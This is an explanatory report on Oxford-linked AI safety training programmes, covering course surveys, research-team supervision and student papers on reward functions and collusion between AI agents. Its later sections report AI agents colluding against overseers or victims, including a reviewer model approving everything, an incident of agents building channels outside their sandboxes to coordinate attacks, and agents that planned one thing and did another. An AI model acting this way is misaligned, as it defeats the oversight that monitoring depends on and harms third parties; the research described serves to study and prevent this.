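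James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that the four fellowships could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. Lovkush then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word. The four would probably have got in anyway, since ARBOx and the fellowships look for similar people. And if two weeks in Oxford had helped them a lot, it was fair to ask what ARENA's three extra weeks added.

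Both readings fit the four cases. Choosing between them would require knowing at least how many people have taken part in ARBOx and what careers similar people who didn't attend went on to have.

In survey results Lester reported for OAISI, participants rated their agreement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills in machine learning for AI safety at an average of 9.15 out of 10, much higher than their agreement with statements about signalling. Participants with more research experience did not seem to find the course less useful for their skills. Lester thought much of the value lay in confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people would struggle to get by studying the same material alone.

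The 9.15 rating is good evidence that participants thought they had learned something, but weaker evidence of how much they learned, because people tend to give generous ratings right after two enjoyable weeks together. ARENA (2026) reported an average of 9.7 for overall enjoyment from its January round. The comparison with signalling is also weak evidence, since participants can't know how much ARBOx helps an application until they have applied for something. Lester acknowledged that such ratings can mislead and said that OAISI was doing a six-month follow-up. Neither the results of that follow-up nor any survey results for ARBOx4 seem to have been made public.

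A direct test of skill would help more than another rating. ARENA already sets applicants a coding test. Either programme could give participants a similar test at the end, or ask them to find the mistakes in an experiment.

Of the 19 people who answered the ARBOx2 survey, 14 were happy with the two-week length and five wanted a longer programme. Lovkush preferred ARBOx to ARENA because it gave much of the value in 40% as much time. Lester agreed that this was true for many participants, but said that someone with five free weeks would probably learn more by spending them all at ARENA.

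The two sides disagreed less than the proposal suggested. Lovkush accepted that ARENA was better than no ARENA, and Lester and Hindmarch both liked the idea of adding week-long research projects to the existing courses. They differed over whether four weeks of projects would teach more than four weeks of exercises. Hindmarch expected projects to teach more if everyone already knew the material, but thought few people would get through it on their own. A participant in ARENA's next round similarly said the course's main benefit was the "structure and motivation" to learn the material at all. Another commenter expected participants to need a lot of help to finish anything in a week on a new subject.

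Nobody has tried both versions on similar groups. ARENA (2026) kept its four-to-five-week format for the autumn, though its summer round included a hackathon as well as the usual final project. ARBOx2 was already something of a compromise, since it gave three of its ten days to projects.

### Which exercises are still worth doing by hand?

A coding agent can now write GPT-2 small or PPO in minutes, and can usually make the code pass an exercise's tests. One commenter on the proposal, who had done both ARENA and MATS, thought that solving the exercises had not helped their research much. They argued that ARENA mostly teaches coding, the part of research that AI can most easily take over, while judgement about experiments is harder to learn.

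ARENA's surveys partly support this. Participants in its sixth round estimated that learning the interpretability week's material alone would have taken them 3.5 weeks. The figure fell to 3.2 in the seventh round and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI help is a plausible reason, but the eighth group also had more academic experience than any before it. The use of coding agents was among the topics that group most often asked ARENA to add.

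Exercises with a single right answer have probably lost the most value. Few safety researchers will ever need to write a raytracer, and an AI agent can search for good training settings. ARENA keeps some sections as groundwork even though they aren't active areas of research, and these are now harder to justify.

Building a transformer once still seems worth a day, because it helps participants catch a coding agent's mistakes. If the agent omits the step that hides later tokens, the program still runs and the training error falls, because the model is copying the tokens it should be predicting. Someone who has written that step will probably suspect the cause, but someone who has only asked for a transformer may take the low error as success. Reinforcement learning may also deserve its place. ARENA's participants thought it would take 3.3 weeks to learn alone, longer than any other subject,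 so a teacher saves them the most time there.

Replications and projects should keep the most value. An agent could have written the code for any of Kamp's measurements, but Kamp's checks showed which ones worked. ARBOx could give this kind of work more time by shortening the day on image networks. Lovkush thought the biggest omission from ARBOx2 was a half-day ARENA exercise, with no coding, in which participants work out how a piece of research would make AI safer.

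## How were students organised into research teams?

Labs put students and recent graduates into small teams, each with a research question and an experienced researcher who gave the team about an hour a week. The teams did most of the work themselves and aimed to produce a paper. FIG, the other programme with Oxford roots, required a few hours a week instead of a whole summer. Its Oxford Group on AI Policy worked on questions for governments.

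### From a question to a paper

A Labs project began with a supervisor, who proposed a question small enough for a team to answer in a few months. One 2023 team, for example, tested whether a language model learns to lie when its reviewer makes predictable mistakes. The broader problem of how to stop AI systems from deceiving people would have been too large for a group of beginners.

The organisers then chose the participants. Applicants for the summer 2024 round filled in a form, took a technical test and had an interview, according to *Apply to LASR Labs* (2024). The organisers wanted strong quantitative skills, some experience of machine learning and a willingness to try things that might not work. They set no fixed requirements for experience, but expected successful applicants to have done some research, worked in industry or started a PhD.

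That summer's participants were to spend the first week studying about a dozen possible projects and criticising the case for each. They would then tell the organisers which they liked best, and the organisers would form the teams. In 2023 everyone had got one of their top-rated projects. A week could only be a start, since researchers often need years to learn which problems are worth working on, but it was much longer than the half-day exercise that Lovkush missed in ARBOx.

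After that the team worked largely alone. Its members read earlier papers, divided up the coding and the mathematics, and brought their results to the supervisor. In 2024 the organisers also offered pair programming, reading groups, talks and career coaching. These were optional, but participants had to accept what the organisers called "accountability", which probably meant regular checks on their progress. Making this compulsory was sensible, because a team that sees its supervisor for an hour a week can easily go two weeks without making progress.

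The team aimed to write a paper in the style of a machine learning workshop. Workshops run alongside the big conferences, accept short papers and unfinished work, and are usually much easier to get into than the conferences. This goal gave participants a deadline, a chance of comments from reviewers outside the AI safety community, and something to show an employer. However, it favours questions that can be answered in a summer and a few pages, and some important ones can't be answered that way.

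### Three hours of supervision each

The student hub's founders thought Labs would be particularly valuable if AI safety was short of mentors, and there was some evidence that it was. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, which support work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Caleb Parikh, a co-author, recalled that junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research when MATS began. Many openings were informal, and people sometimes found them by sending a cold email or meeting someone at a conference. MATS generally had many more qualified applicants than places. A lack of money could also have kept those people out, but money is easier to find quickly than experienced researchers, who take years to train.

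A supervisor who gives a team one hour a week for 12 weeks spends 12 hours. For a team of four, that comes to

12 weeks × 1 hour ÷ 4 people = 3 hours per participant

A supervisor who meets a team of four together for an hour a week spends 12 hours over a 12-week summer. Meeting each member separately would take 48 hours, so group meetings let a researcher with 12 hours to spare help four people instead of one. If all four work 40 hours a week, they put in 1,920 hours in total, or 160 for each hour of the supervisor's time.

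The three hours are the supervisor's time per participant. A participant who goes to every meeting gets 12 hours with an expert, shared with three other people.

Supervising a team probably takes more than an hour a week, the rough figure the founders gave without explaining what it covered. Besides meeting the team, a supervisor has to think of the question, check that nobody has already answered it and read drafts. Reviewers' comments may arrive months after the programme has ended. The figure also leaves out the time the organisers spent on recruiting and chasing. Practice may have changed too, because one participant in the 2024 round praised a supervisor for being "very hands-on", which suggests more than an hour a week.

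Beginners may also waste time without closer supervision. Four people can find each other's coding mistakes, but if none of them has done research before, they may spend six days on an experiment that an expert would have stopped on the first afternoon. The arrangement makes most sense when students have much more time to spare than experts do, which was the situation the founders had in mind.

### The Oxford projects of 2022

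The first round seems to have been for Oxford students, who were probably paid. Bergal and colleagues list a $60,000 grant to Julia Karbing in June 2022 for paid internships that would let "promising Oxford students" try supervised AI safety research. By September, the founders of the student hub were describing supervised projects they had run. The grant probably paid for those projects, since they closely match its purpose.

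Oxford's two hubs probably had an organiser in common when Labs began. The grant shows that AI Safety Hub's future director was already raising money for Oxford students to do research three months before that hub got its first funding.

At least one paper came out of the Oxford projects. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied why an AI system can get worse at its real task when it is trained too hard on an imperfect measure of success. In a post about the paper with the same title, the team wrote that it had done the work in the "OxAI Safety Labs program" with Joar Skalse as mentor.

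The team didn't say which year it took part. It was most likely 2022, because the programme's name points to the student hub and the paper isn't one of the five from the summer of 2023.

The team was mainly from Oxford. Of the paper's five authors besides Skalse, four (Jacek Karwowski, Xingjian Bai, Charlie Griffin and Oliver Hayman) listed Oxford's Department of Computer Science as their affiliation, and Klaus Kiendlhofer was independent. These affiliations date from October 2023, so one or two could have been different when the project started.

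The final version, by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. This was a better result than the workshop paper that Labs teams were aiming for. If the project started in the summer of 2022, the team took more than a year to release a preprint, a version posted online before or during peer review. The students probably worked unpaid for some of that time, and Skalse probably gave much more than an hour a week for one summer.

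It is unclear how many other teams there were in 2022 or what became of them, so the Goodhart paper could have been typical of the round or by far its best result. The organisers' list of topics from their early rounds includes concept extrapolation, which roughly means getting an AI system to sensibly apply what it has learned in situations unlike its training. None of the five papers from 2023 covers this topic, so another Oxford team may have worked on it in 2022.

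### Five teams in the summer of 2023

AI Safety Hub's 2023 round lasted 12 weeks, and people could take part full-time or part-time. The organisers said teams had three to five members, and the five teams they listed had four or five each, with 22 people in total. At an hour a week for each team, the supervisors would have given 60 hours in total, or about two and three-quarter hours per participant.

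The participants weren't paid, because the organisers lacked the money. An unpaid summer rules out many students who need to earn money between terms, though the part-time option would have let some of them keep a job. Other groups in the field also had trouble with funding. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund became more selective at the end of 2022, when less money was available for work on the long-term future. By its new standard, the fund would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

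Nobody seems to have published how many of the 22 were Oxford students. The organisers named the participants but not their universities, and Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*, mentions matching "students with mentors" but not Oxford. Besides Louis Thomson, one link to Oxford was Skalse, who returned to supervise a team that compared ways of specifying an AI system's goals.

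Labs had probably stopped being a programme for Oxford students a year before it left for London. The 2022 grant was specifically for Oxford students, but by 2023 they were one of many groups that could apply.

The organisers also found more mentors by using quite junior researchers. Francis Rhys Ward, who supervised the team on deception, had received a grant towards a PhD at Imperial College London only a year earlier. A doctoral student can know one subject well enough to guide four or five beginners through it, and may have more time for them than a professor.

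### The move to London

The summer 2024 round was the first under the name LASR Labs. Teams of four were to work full-time and in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI. The organisers advertised travel expenses and free lunch and dinner on weekdays, but no stipend. For the next round, Robertson offered a stipend of £11,000.

| Round | Time | Team size | What participants received |
|---|---|---|---|
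| 2022, Oxford | Unclear | Five students in the one known team | Probably pay |
| Summer 2023 | 12 weeks, full-time or part-time | 3 to 5 | No pay |
| Summer 2024, London | 12 weeks, full-time | 4 | Travel expenses and weekday meals |
| Four rounds from spring 2025 to summer 2026, London | 13 weeks, full-time | 3 to 4 | £11,000, food and travel |
| Winter 2027, London | 13 weeks, full-time | 3 to 4 | £15,000, food and flights |

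LASR's stipend was about £850 a week until the summer of 2026 and will be about £1,150 a week for the round that starts in January 2027. This makes a three-month break from a job much easier to afford than in the unpaid summer of 2023.

Arcadia Impact, a London charity that runs training and research programmes on the risks of advanced AI, counts LASR Labs among its core training programmes. The two have been connected since at least October 2024, when a grant funded LASR and several other Arcadia projects, according to Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact — EA and AI Group Support in London*. LASR has also received money under its own name, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. It is unclear exactly when Arcadia took over from AI Safety Hub, or what happened to the latter afterwards.

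People from anywhere can apply. Robertson sent the autumn 2024 call to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, and the organisers help participants from abroad with visas. They report that past participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google, and have included people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. A second-year student would struggle to compete with applicants this experienced.

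The research topics have changed too. The Goodhart team and Skalse's 2023 team both worked on the theory of reward functions. By summer 2025, most LASR projects were about monitoring and controlling AI systems, according to *LASR Labs applications open*. Some teams looked for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, and others used only its written output. LASR now wants every project to address a specific way AI could cause a catastrophe. This should keep teams from choosing a problem merely because it is neat, but it may leave less room for abstract work like the Goodhart paper.

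At least two early participants have returned as supervisors. Charlie Griffin, from the Goodhart team, was one of six supervisors in summer 2025. Felix Hofstätter, who worked on the deception project in 2023, was at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research by the time he supervised in a 2026 round. This is the most encouraging evidence for the founders' idea about mentors, because a programme that produces supervisors can increase the number available as well as divide the time of existing ones among more students. But two is a small number, and both might have become researchers without Labs.

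### How many papers were published?

Soon after the 2023 round, three of the five teams had papers accepted at workshops of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and the other two teams' papers were under review. By the following April, four of the five had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR.

All five papers from 2024 got into NeurIPS workshops, according to *LASR Labs Summer 2025 applications are open*. The spring 2025 round did better, with half of its papers accepted at NeurIPS, as *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open!* reports. The organisers later reported that the main NeurIPS conference accepted three papers in 2025 and chose one for a talk, which few accepted papers get. If all three came from the spring round, that round produced six papers. LASR also won a best paper award in 2025 at a workshop of ICML, another big conference.

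This is a very good record for teams that have about three months and often include people new to the field. The main NeurIPS conference rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, so moving from workshops to the main conference was a significant advance.

The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Since 2023 the organisers have added pay, full-time attendance, an extra week, and supervisors from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They probably also have more applicants to choose from. Any of these changes could have helped. The Goodhart team got a paper into the main ICLR conference with few of these advantages, although the paper seems to have taken much longer than three months.

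The numbers come from advertisements for the programme, so the organisers had a reason to pick the most flattering ones. They reported workshop papers for 2024 and conference papers for 2025, so the two years are hard to compare exactly. But conferences publish lists of accepted papers, so anyone could check these claims, which gives the organisers a reason not to invent them. A bigger limitation is that reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is new and sound, so acceptance doesn't show that it makes AI safer.

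### What the move meant for Oxford students

LASR began by paying Oxford students to do research in Oxford, and no longer runs there. Oxford students can still apply, but the dates now overlap with term. The summer 2024 round ran from 1 July to 20 September, well inside the long vacation. The summer 2026 round ran from 20 July to 16 October, by which time Oxford's teaching has normally started. The winter rounds take up the whole of Hilary term.

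This makes LASR impractical for most undergraduates until they have finished their degrees. Someone who graduates in June can start in July, and a DPhil student may be able to arrange a term away. A second-year would have to miss teaching or suspend their studies, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to find out whether they like research. In 2022, such a student could have tried a summer project.

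Those who get a place are much better off than the 2023 participants. They are paid, and they spend three months in an office with people from Apollo Research and other AI safety organisations, who may later be their colleagues or employers. Participants in the 2024 round rated their likelihood of recommending LASR at 9.25 out of 10 on average.

The move probably helped the field, because a programme that recruits everywhere can choose stronger teams and London has more potential supervisors than Oxford. But it was bad for Oxford's undergraduates, because it left a gap between the introductory courses in Oxford and full-time research.

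OAISI tries to fill some of this gap with its Thursday project evenings, which it also held for a time at Merton College. It was collecting a list of projects that researchers wanted done but had no time for, and people could come along, find a group and start on one. Like the Labs model, this starts with a researcher's question and a small team. But without the weekly hour with the researcher, a team can easily get stuck or lose heart.

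### Policy projects alongside a degree

The Oxford Group on AI Policy, part of FIG's early programme, required much less time than Labs. Members worked five to ten hours a week in teams of two to five, and each team met weekly to work together and sort out problems. FIG's founder, Suryansh Mehta, organised the group, which aimed to inform governments' responses to AI and help members find out whether policy work suited them.

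Five to ten hours a week adds up to 40 to 80 hours over an eight-week Oxford term. A full-time Labs participant would have worked about 480 hours in 12 weeks. A student could fit the policy group around a degree, but the projects had to be short and well defined. In 40 hours, one person can probably write a decent memo or review existing work on a question, but original research usually takes longer.

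As in Labs, more experienced people proposed the questions. Claire Dennis, a former US diplomat at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offered projects on a possible United Nations agency for AI and on the concentration of power. Ben Bucknall, also at GovAI, offered one on structured access, in which outsiders can test a model under controlled conditions without being given a copy. Konstantin Pilz, a master's student at Georgetown University in Washington, proposed studying whether advanced AI models could protect people against the spread of weaker ones.

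The organisers expected most members, especially those with relevant expertise, to take on small projects of their own instead of working as research assistants. This helps members learn, because they have to decide what matters and defend their decisions. But a project lead with a deadline might well get more out of an assistant who looks things up. Labs involved a similar trade-off, though each team there had a whole summer to make up for a slow start.

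Policy projects need no computing budget and little technical training, so a historian or a lawyer in a student group can contribute from the first week. But it is harder to tell whether these projects have worked. Reviewers accept or reject a machine learning paper, while a useful memo may go to one official and never be published. FIG described the projects in advance, but there is no count of finished work to compare with LASR's papers.

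FIG's philosophy projects were organised in a similar way. One of the philosophers involved, Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, used decision theory to predict how advanced AI agents would behave and looked for ways to ensure that they would let people turn them off. Another philosopher offered projects on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern.

This way of working was easy to extend beyond Oxford because a team that meets once a week can do so by video call. Pilz led projects for a group named after Oxford while studying in Washington. FIG is now remote-first but still has some Oxford connections. It has worked with researchers including Julian Jacobs, an Oxford doctoral student who also studies the political effects of technological change at Google DeepMind.

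In 2026, FIG offers part-time research projects in AI policy and philosophy for safe AI. Unlike LASR, FIG is still practical for an Oxford undergraduate during term, though their teammates may live anywhere.

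## What did the student teams find about reward functions and collusion?

Two of the five Labs teams from summer 2023 worked on theory. Joar Skalse's team showed that rewarding a learning agent for each step, the usual way of giving it a goal, can't express some quite simple goals. It also found gaps in every practical alternative it studied. Lewis Hammond's team defined collusion between AI agents and proposed three ways to reduce it in a simple repeated game.

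### Goals as rewards for single steps

A reinforcement learning agent moves between states by choosing actions. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A Markov reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action and s′ is the state afterwards. "Markov" means that the number depends only on that step.

The designer also chooses a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The score of a policy π is its average discounted total over everything that might happen:

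J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

These scores rank all the policies from best to worst, with ties allowed.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared this method with 16 others. By their definition, one method can express another if, in every environment with a finite number of states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compared whole rankings, not just the best policies, because training often fails to find the best policy, so a useful goal should also show which of two flawed policies is better. This standard is demanding, since a method fails if it puts two terrible policies in the wrong order.

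### Tea on one shelf, coffee on the other

In an invented example, a robot goes back and forth between two shelves and puts either tea (a) or coffee (b) on each. Its owner wants tea on one shelf and coffee on the other, but doesn't mind which goes where. If (a, b) means tea on the first shelf and coffee on the second, the only optimal policies should be (a, b) and (b, a).

No Markov reward can achieve this, because an agent can choose its optimal actions state by state. If (a, b) and (b, a) are both optimal, then tea and coffee are both optimal at each shelf. Any combination of them is therefore optimal too, including (a, a) and (b, b), which the owner doesn't want.

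The scores show the same thing. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start at either shelf, and write r₁(a) for the reward for tea on the first shelf, and so on. Then

J(a, b) = [r₁(a) + r₂(b)] / 2(1 − γ)

and the other three scores have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

J(a, b) + J(b, a) = J(a, a) + J(b, b)

If the two policies on the left tie for the best score, the two on the right must have that score too. Subramani and colleagues proved their version of this result with the same two-state layout, adapting a proof by other researchers.

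They also showed how other methods avoid the problem. One applies a function to the final score. The robot could get −1 for tea on the first shelf or coffee on the second, and +1 for the opposite choices. Then (a, b) gets −1 at every step, (b, a) gets +1, and the two unwanted policies average 0. Taking the absolute value of the score puts (a, b) and (b, a) joint first. Another method uses a reward machine, whose small memory lets the reward depend on earlier steps. It could reward the robot for putting down a different product from last time.

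The owner could also add the other shelf's contents to the robot's state description, which would let an ordinary Markov reward work. So the result depends partly on how the designer describes the world. But the designer has to notice that the description is missing something, which is much harder in a complicated task than with two shelves.

### Never falling into a pit

The team's second example is like a robot beside a pit. At each time step, the robot enters the pit with probability α and otherwise stays where it is. Once in the pit, it can never get out.

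In linear temporal logic, a goal is a sentence that is true or false of everything the robot ever does, such as "the robot never enters the pit". A policy's score is the probability that the sentence is true. The score is 1 if α is 0, but it is 0 if α is even slightly higher, because the robot is then certain to fall in eventually.

Markov rewards can't produce this jump, because a tiny change in a policy makes only a tiny change in its discounted score. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins outside the pit, and γ is 0.99. A robot that never steps in scores 100. One that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stepping in at each step scores about 91, even though it is certain to fall in eventually.

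The jump may not be an advantage. The temporal logic goal gives the same score, 0, to a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of stepping in and to one with an even chance, so it doesn't reward a robot for becoming more careful. A typical neural-network policy gives every action at least a tiny probability, so every version of it would score 0 and training would have no differences in score to learn from.

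Other methods have different gaps, and the table gives a goal that each can't express.

| Method | How it scores a policy | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Discounted total of the rewards for each step | Tea on one shelf and coffee on the other |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | As above, with a bonus or penalty for how the policy spreads its choices | Tea on one shelf and coffee on the other |
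| Reward machines | Discounted total, with a small memory | Never falling, with every chance of falling equally bad |
| Limit average rewards | Average reward per step in the long run | A preference between two routes to the same final resting place |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a sentence is true | A ranking of three fixed policies as good, middling and bad in a fully predictable world |
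| Scores for whole histories | Average score of everything that happens | A 50% chance of some outcome, with no credit for a higher chance |

The gap in limit average rewards could be serious. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to the charger and then stays there for ever gets the same average reward as one that goes round the vase, because the first few steps don't affect an average taken over an infinite time.

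### Is there an order from weakest to strongest?

AI Safety Hub announced that the team had arranged the 17 methods in a "total preorder", meaning that any two can be compared, although they may tie. The published paper calls it only a preorder, which allows two methods to be incomparable.

The paper is right. Of the two, only Markov rewards can rank three policies as good, middling and bad, and only temporal logic can express the pit goal, so neither can express everything the other can. The paper names five methods, including temporal logic, limit average rewards and reward machines, each of which can express a ranking that the other four can't. The mistake may have come from the team's use of "total preorder" for something else, the ranking of policies that each goal produces.

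The team settled all 289 ordered pairs of methods, counting each method paired with itself. Some apparently different methods turned out to be equally expressive. For example, applying any function you like to each history's total reward is as expressive as giving each history any score you like. The proof uses rewards that give every history a different total, so the function can map each total to the right score for that history.

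This works in mathematics, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and would soon confuse two labels. One of the more expressive methods may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. A small world with 100 states and four actions could need 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 of them. A list that directly ranks every policy can express anything, but it is useless for training. The team suspected that none of the most expressive methods was practical in general, but didn't test this.

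### How much do the gaps matter?

The answer depends partly on whether the missing goals are sensible. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms of rationality acts as if maximising the average value of some score. Someone who wants a 50% chance of an outcome, but doesn't care whether the chance is any higher, breaks one of these axioms. An economist might reasonably blame that goal rather than the methods that fail to express it.

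This reply doesn't work for the shelves or the pit. Both goals can be expressed as a score for whole histories, so they don't conflict with maximising an average score. Markov rewards can't express them only because they have to break that score into separate, discounted steps. I therefore think these goals are much better evidence against Markov rewards than the 50% goal.

The gaps also matter for reward models. The team mentions one that learned to score a simulated robot's backflips from human judgements. Such a model usually gives a number to each step, which assumes that a Markov reward is enough. If people care about something that spans several steps, collecting more of their judgements may not fix the error. This is less of a problem for chatbots because the state normally includes all the text so far, so a score for a finished answer is an ordinary Markov reward.

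The team also didn't ask how closely one method can approximate another. In the pit example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 gives the distant future more weight, and the slightly careless robot's score falls from 91% of the perfect robot's to about 9%. This change is less sharp than the jump in temporal logic, but it may be close enough.

The paper also deals only with policies that depend on the current state alone. If agents can remember earlier states, every proof that one method can't express another still holds, but some of the positive results fail. Reward machines, which are near the bottom of the team's diagram, can then express rankings that some methods near the top can't.

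The paper was probably the one from this round that ICLR 2024 accepted, since at least three of the other four went to NeurIPS workshops. Max Heitmann, one of the four participants, listed an Oxford affiliation. So did Charlie Griffin, who had worked on the Goodhart paper and joined this one as an author.

### What counts as collusion?

A designer can give each of several agents a well-stated goal and still get a bad result when the agents interact. Two pricing programs, each told to earn as much as possible, may learn to keep prices high at their customers' expense. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) wanted a definition of collusion that would apply beyond the narrow settings earlier researchers had studied.

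A further reason for the project, according to AI Safety Hub, was that several proposals for making AI safer rely on one AI system checking another and could fail if the two learn to collude. For example, a program that writes code and a program that reviews it might both get higher rewards if the reviewer approves everything.

The definition uses partially observable stochastic games, in which several agents act at the same time and each sees only part of the situation. Their actions, and perhaps chance, determine everyone's rewards and what happens next.

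Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) restate the definition in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. It requires at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody can be both. Let π and π′ be two sets of policies, each with one policy for every agent, and let U be an agent's expected payoff. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

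It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, which means that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. This makes strong collusion stable, and therefore more worrying.

The team's definition of collusion doesn't require secrecy or intent, though people usually associate collusion with both. The team reasoned that victims suffer the same harm either way, and it didn't want to assume that AI systems have intentions. The definition seems sensible for pricing programs, which may never exchange a message.

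However, the weak definition covers too much. Two footballers who start passing to each other gain at the other team's expense, so by this definition they collude relative to a baseline in which they never passed. The common idea of collusion is a secret agreement that breaks a rule, and when the student team dropped secrecy from its definition, it also dropped the rule-breaking. The definition works best when someone has already chosen a baseline of acceptable behaviour, such as normal competition between sellers.

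### A worked example with two sellers

The team applied its ideas to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The illustrative calculations below use invented payoffs and do not come from the paper.

Two sellers set a price each day. The table shows what a seller earns.

| | Other seller keeps its price high | Other seller cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
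| Keep price high | 3 | 0 |
| Cut price | 5 | 1 |

On any single day, a seller earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other seller does. But both sellers would rather earn 3 every day than 1. The game has to include the buyers, who prefer low prices, because there is no collusion without a victim.

Suppose each seller keeps its price high until the other cuts, then cuts for ever. A seller that goes along with this earns 3 a day, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A seller that cuts today earns 5, then 1 a day from tomorrow. High prices last if

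3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Constant price-cutting is always an equilibrium. So when γ is at least 0.5, the high-price arrangement is strongly collusive relative to normal competition. Below 0.5, it is weakly collusive, but each seller would gain by breaking it.

A designer who wants to prevent collusion could increase the payoff for betrayal. Raising it from 5 to 8 lifts the threshold to (8 − 3)/(8 − 1) = 5/7, or about 0.71, so only more patient sellers will keep prices high.

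The sellers could instead take turns to cut prices, so that each earns 8 one day and 0 the next. That averages 4 a day, which is better than 3. The seller whose turn it is to earn 0 could cut as well and earn 1, but would then face cut prices for ever. Taking turns is stable if 8γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1/(1 − γ), which holds when γ is at least 1/7. With the original payoff of 5, γ had to be at least 1/4. Raising the payoff from 5 to 8 makes constant high prices harder to sustain, but makes taking turns easier to sustain and more profitable. Whether taking turns is collusion depends on whether the buyers also lose.

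Two other changes do better here, as the table shows.

| Change to the game | γ needed for constant high prices | γ needed for taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Raise the reward for betrayal from 5 to 8 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Raise the payoff when both cut from 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Let each seller see the other's price a day late | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The third change works because it makes normal competition less harmful to the sellers, and so less useful as a punishment. The delay works because it gives a seller that stops colluding an extra day before the punishment starts.

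Most textbooks exclude a betrayal reward of 8 because they require two cooperating players to earn more in total than a betrayer and its victim, and here 3 + 3 is less than 8 + 0. Under that rule, the reward for betrayal must be below 6, which keeps the threshold for constant high prices below 0.6.

### What the collusion team proved and tested

According to AI Safety Hub, the team proposed three mechanisms that provably reduce collusion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each of which changes some element of the game. The team reported that both theory and experiments supported the mechanisms, but didn't name them or give any figures in its abstract.

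The experiments used independent Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from action a in state s. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just learned:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, η sets how fast the agent learns, and the maximum is over its possible next actions a′. "Independent" means that each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings and doesn't try to work out what they want.

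Experiments were worth doing because an equilibrium calculation can show that collusion would be stable, but not whether learning agents would arrive at it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which appeared later, at the ICML conference in July 2025, proves that agents learning against copies of themselves learn to cooperate if their starting estimates are optimistic enough. This supports the students' decision to leave intention out of the definition, since nobody has to tell such agents to collude.

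The main limitation of the team's work is that the game is simple. The organisers suggested that future researchers could study more complex games and the drawbacks of the mechanisms. These drawbacks could be large, since a delay in seeing prices might prevent collusion but would also slow down honest sellers responding to a rival's discount.

Foxabbott and colleagues presented the paper as a spotlight at the Multi-Agent Security workshop at NeurIPS in December 2023.

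### How later researchers used the definition

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), a report by the team's supervisor and many co-authors, describes collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, along with conflict and poor coordination. It also lists seven risk factors behind these failures. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, a paper from May 2026, cites the students' paper.

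Rose and colleagues, several of them at Oxford, engaged with the definition most closely but rejected it for their purposes. They wanted to detect collusion between language-model agents by reading the models' internal activity. They objected that the definition needs a known payoff for every agent, while it isn't clear that a language model has consistent preferences. They also objected that agents can change roles during a game, and that the definition doesn't require communication. In their view, agents that don't communicate are coordinating rather than colluding.

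The objection about payoffs is strong for language models but much weaker for the Q-learning agents the students studied, because a designer writes down each agent's rewards. Calling these rewards "payoffs" needn't imply that the agents want anything.

Rose and colleagues also pointed to a recent security incident in which AI agents built communication channels outside their sandboxes and coordinated attacks on third parties, including the AI company Hugging Face. None of the agents was worse off. The students' definition could still cover the incident by counting Hugging Face as a player, but someone would have to decide what the attacking agents gained.

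In the replacement definition, a group colludes if its members have communicated and all take an action that an outside party has classed as harmful. Communication includes messages passed through others and watching what others did earlier. The harm condition solves the footballers' problem, because nobody classes passing as harmful. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also have required the communication to cause the harm, but checking that usually means rerunning events without the messages. Because the definition omits this requirement, two agents that discuss the weather and then separately do the same harmful thing count as colluding.

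Recent experiments suggest that the students were right not to require an explicit agreement. In one set of tests that Rose and colleagues used, agents colluded in 229 episodes but mentioned the coordination in only two. In *Colosseum* (2026), by contrast, language-model agents often planned in their messages to collude and then acted differently. A definition based on what agents agreed would miss nearly all of the 229 episodes and count many plans that the agents never carried out.

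## What did the student teams find about language models?

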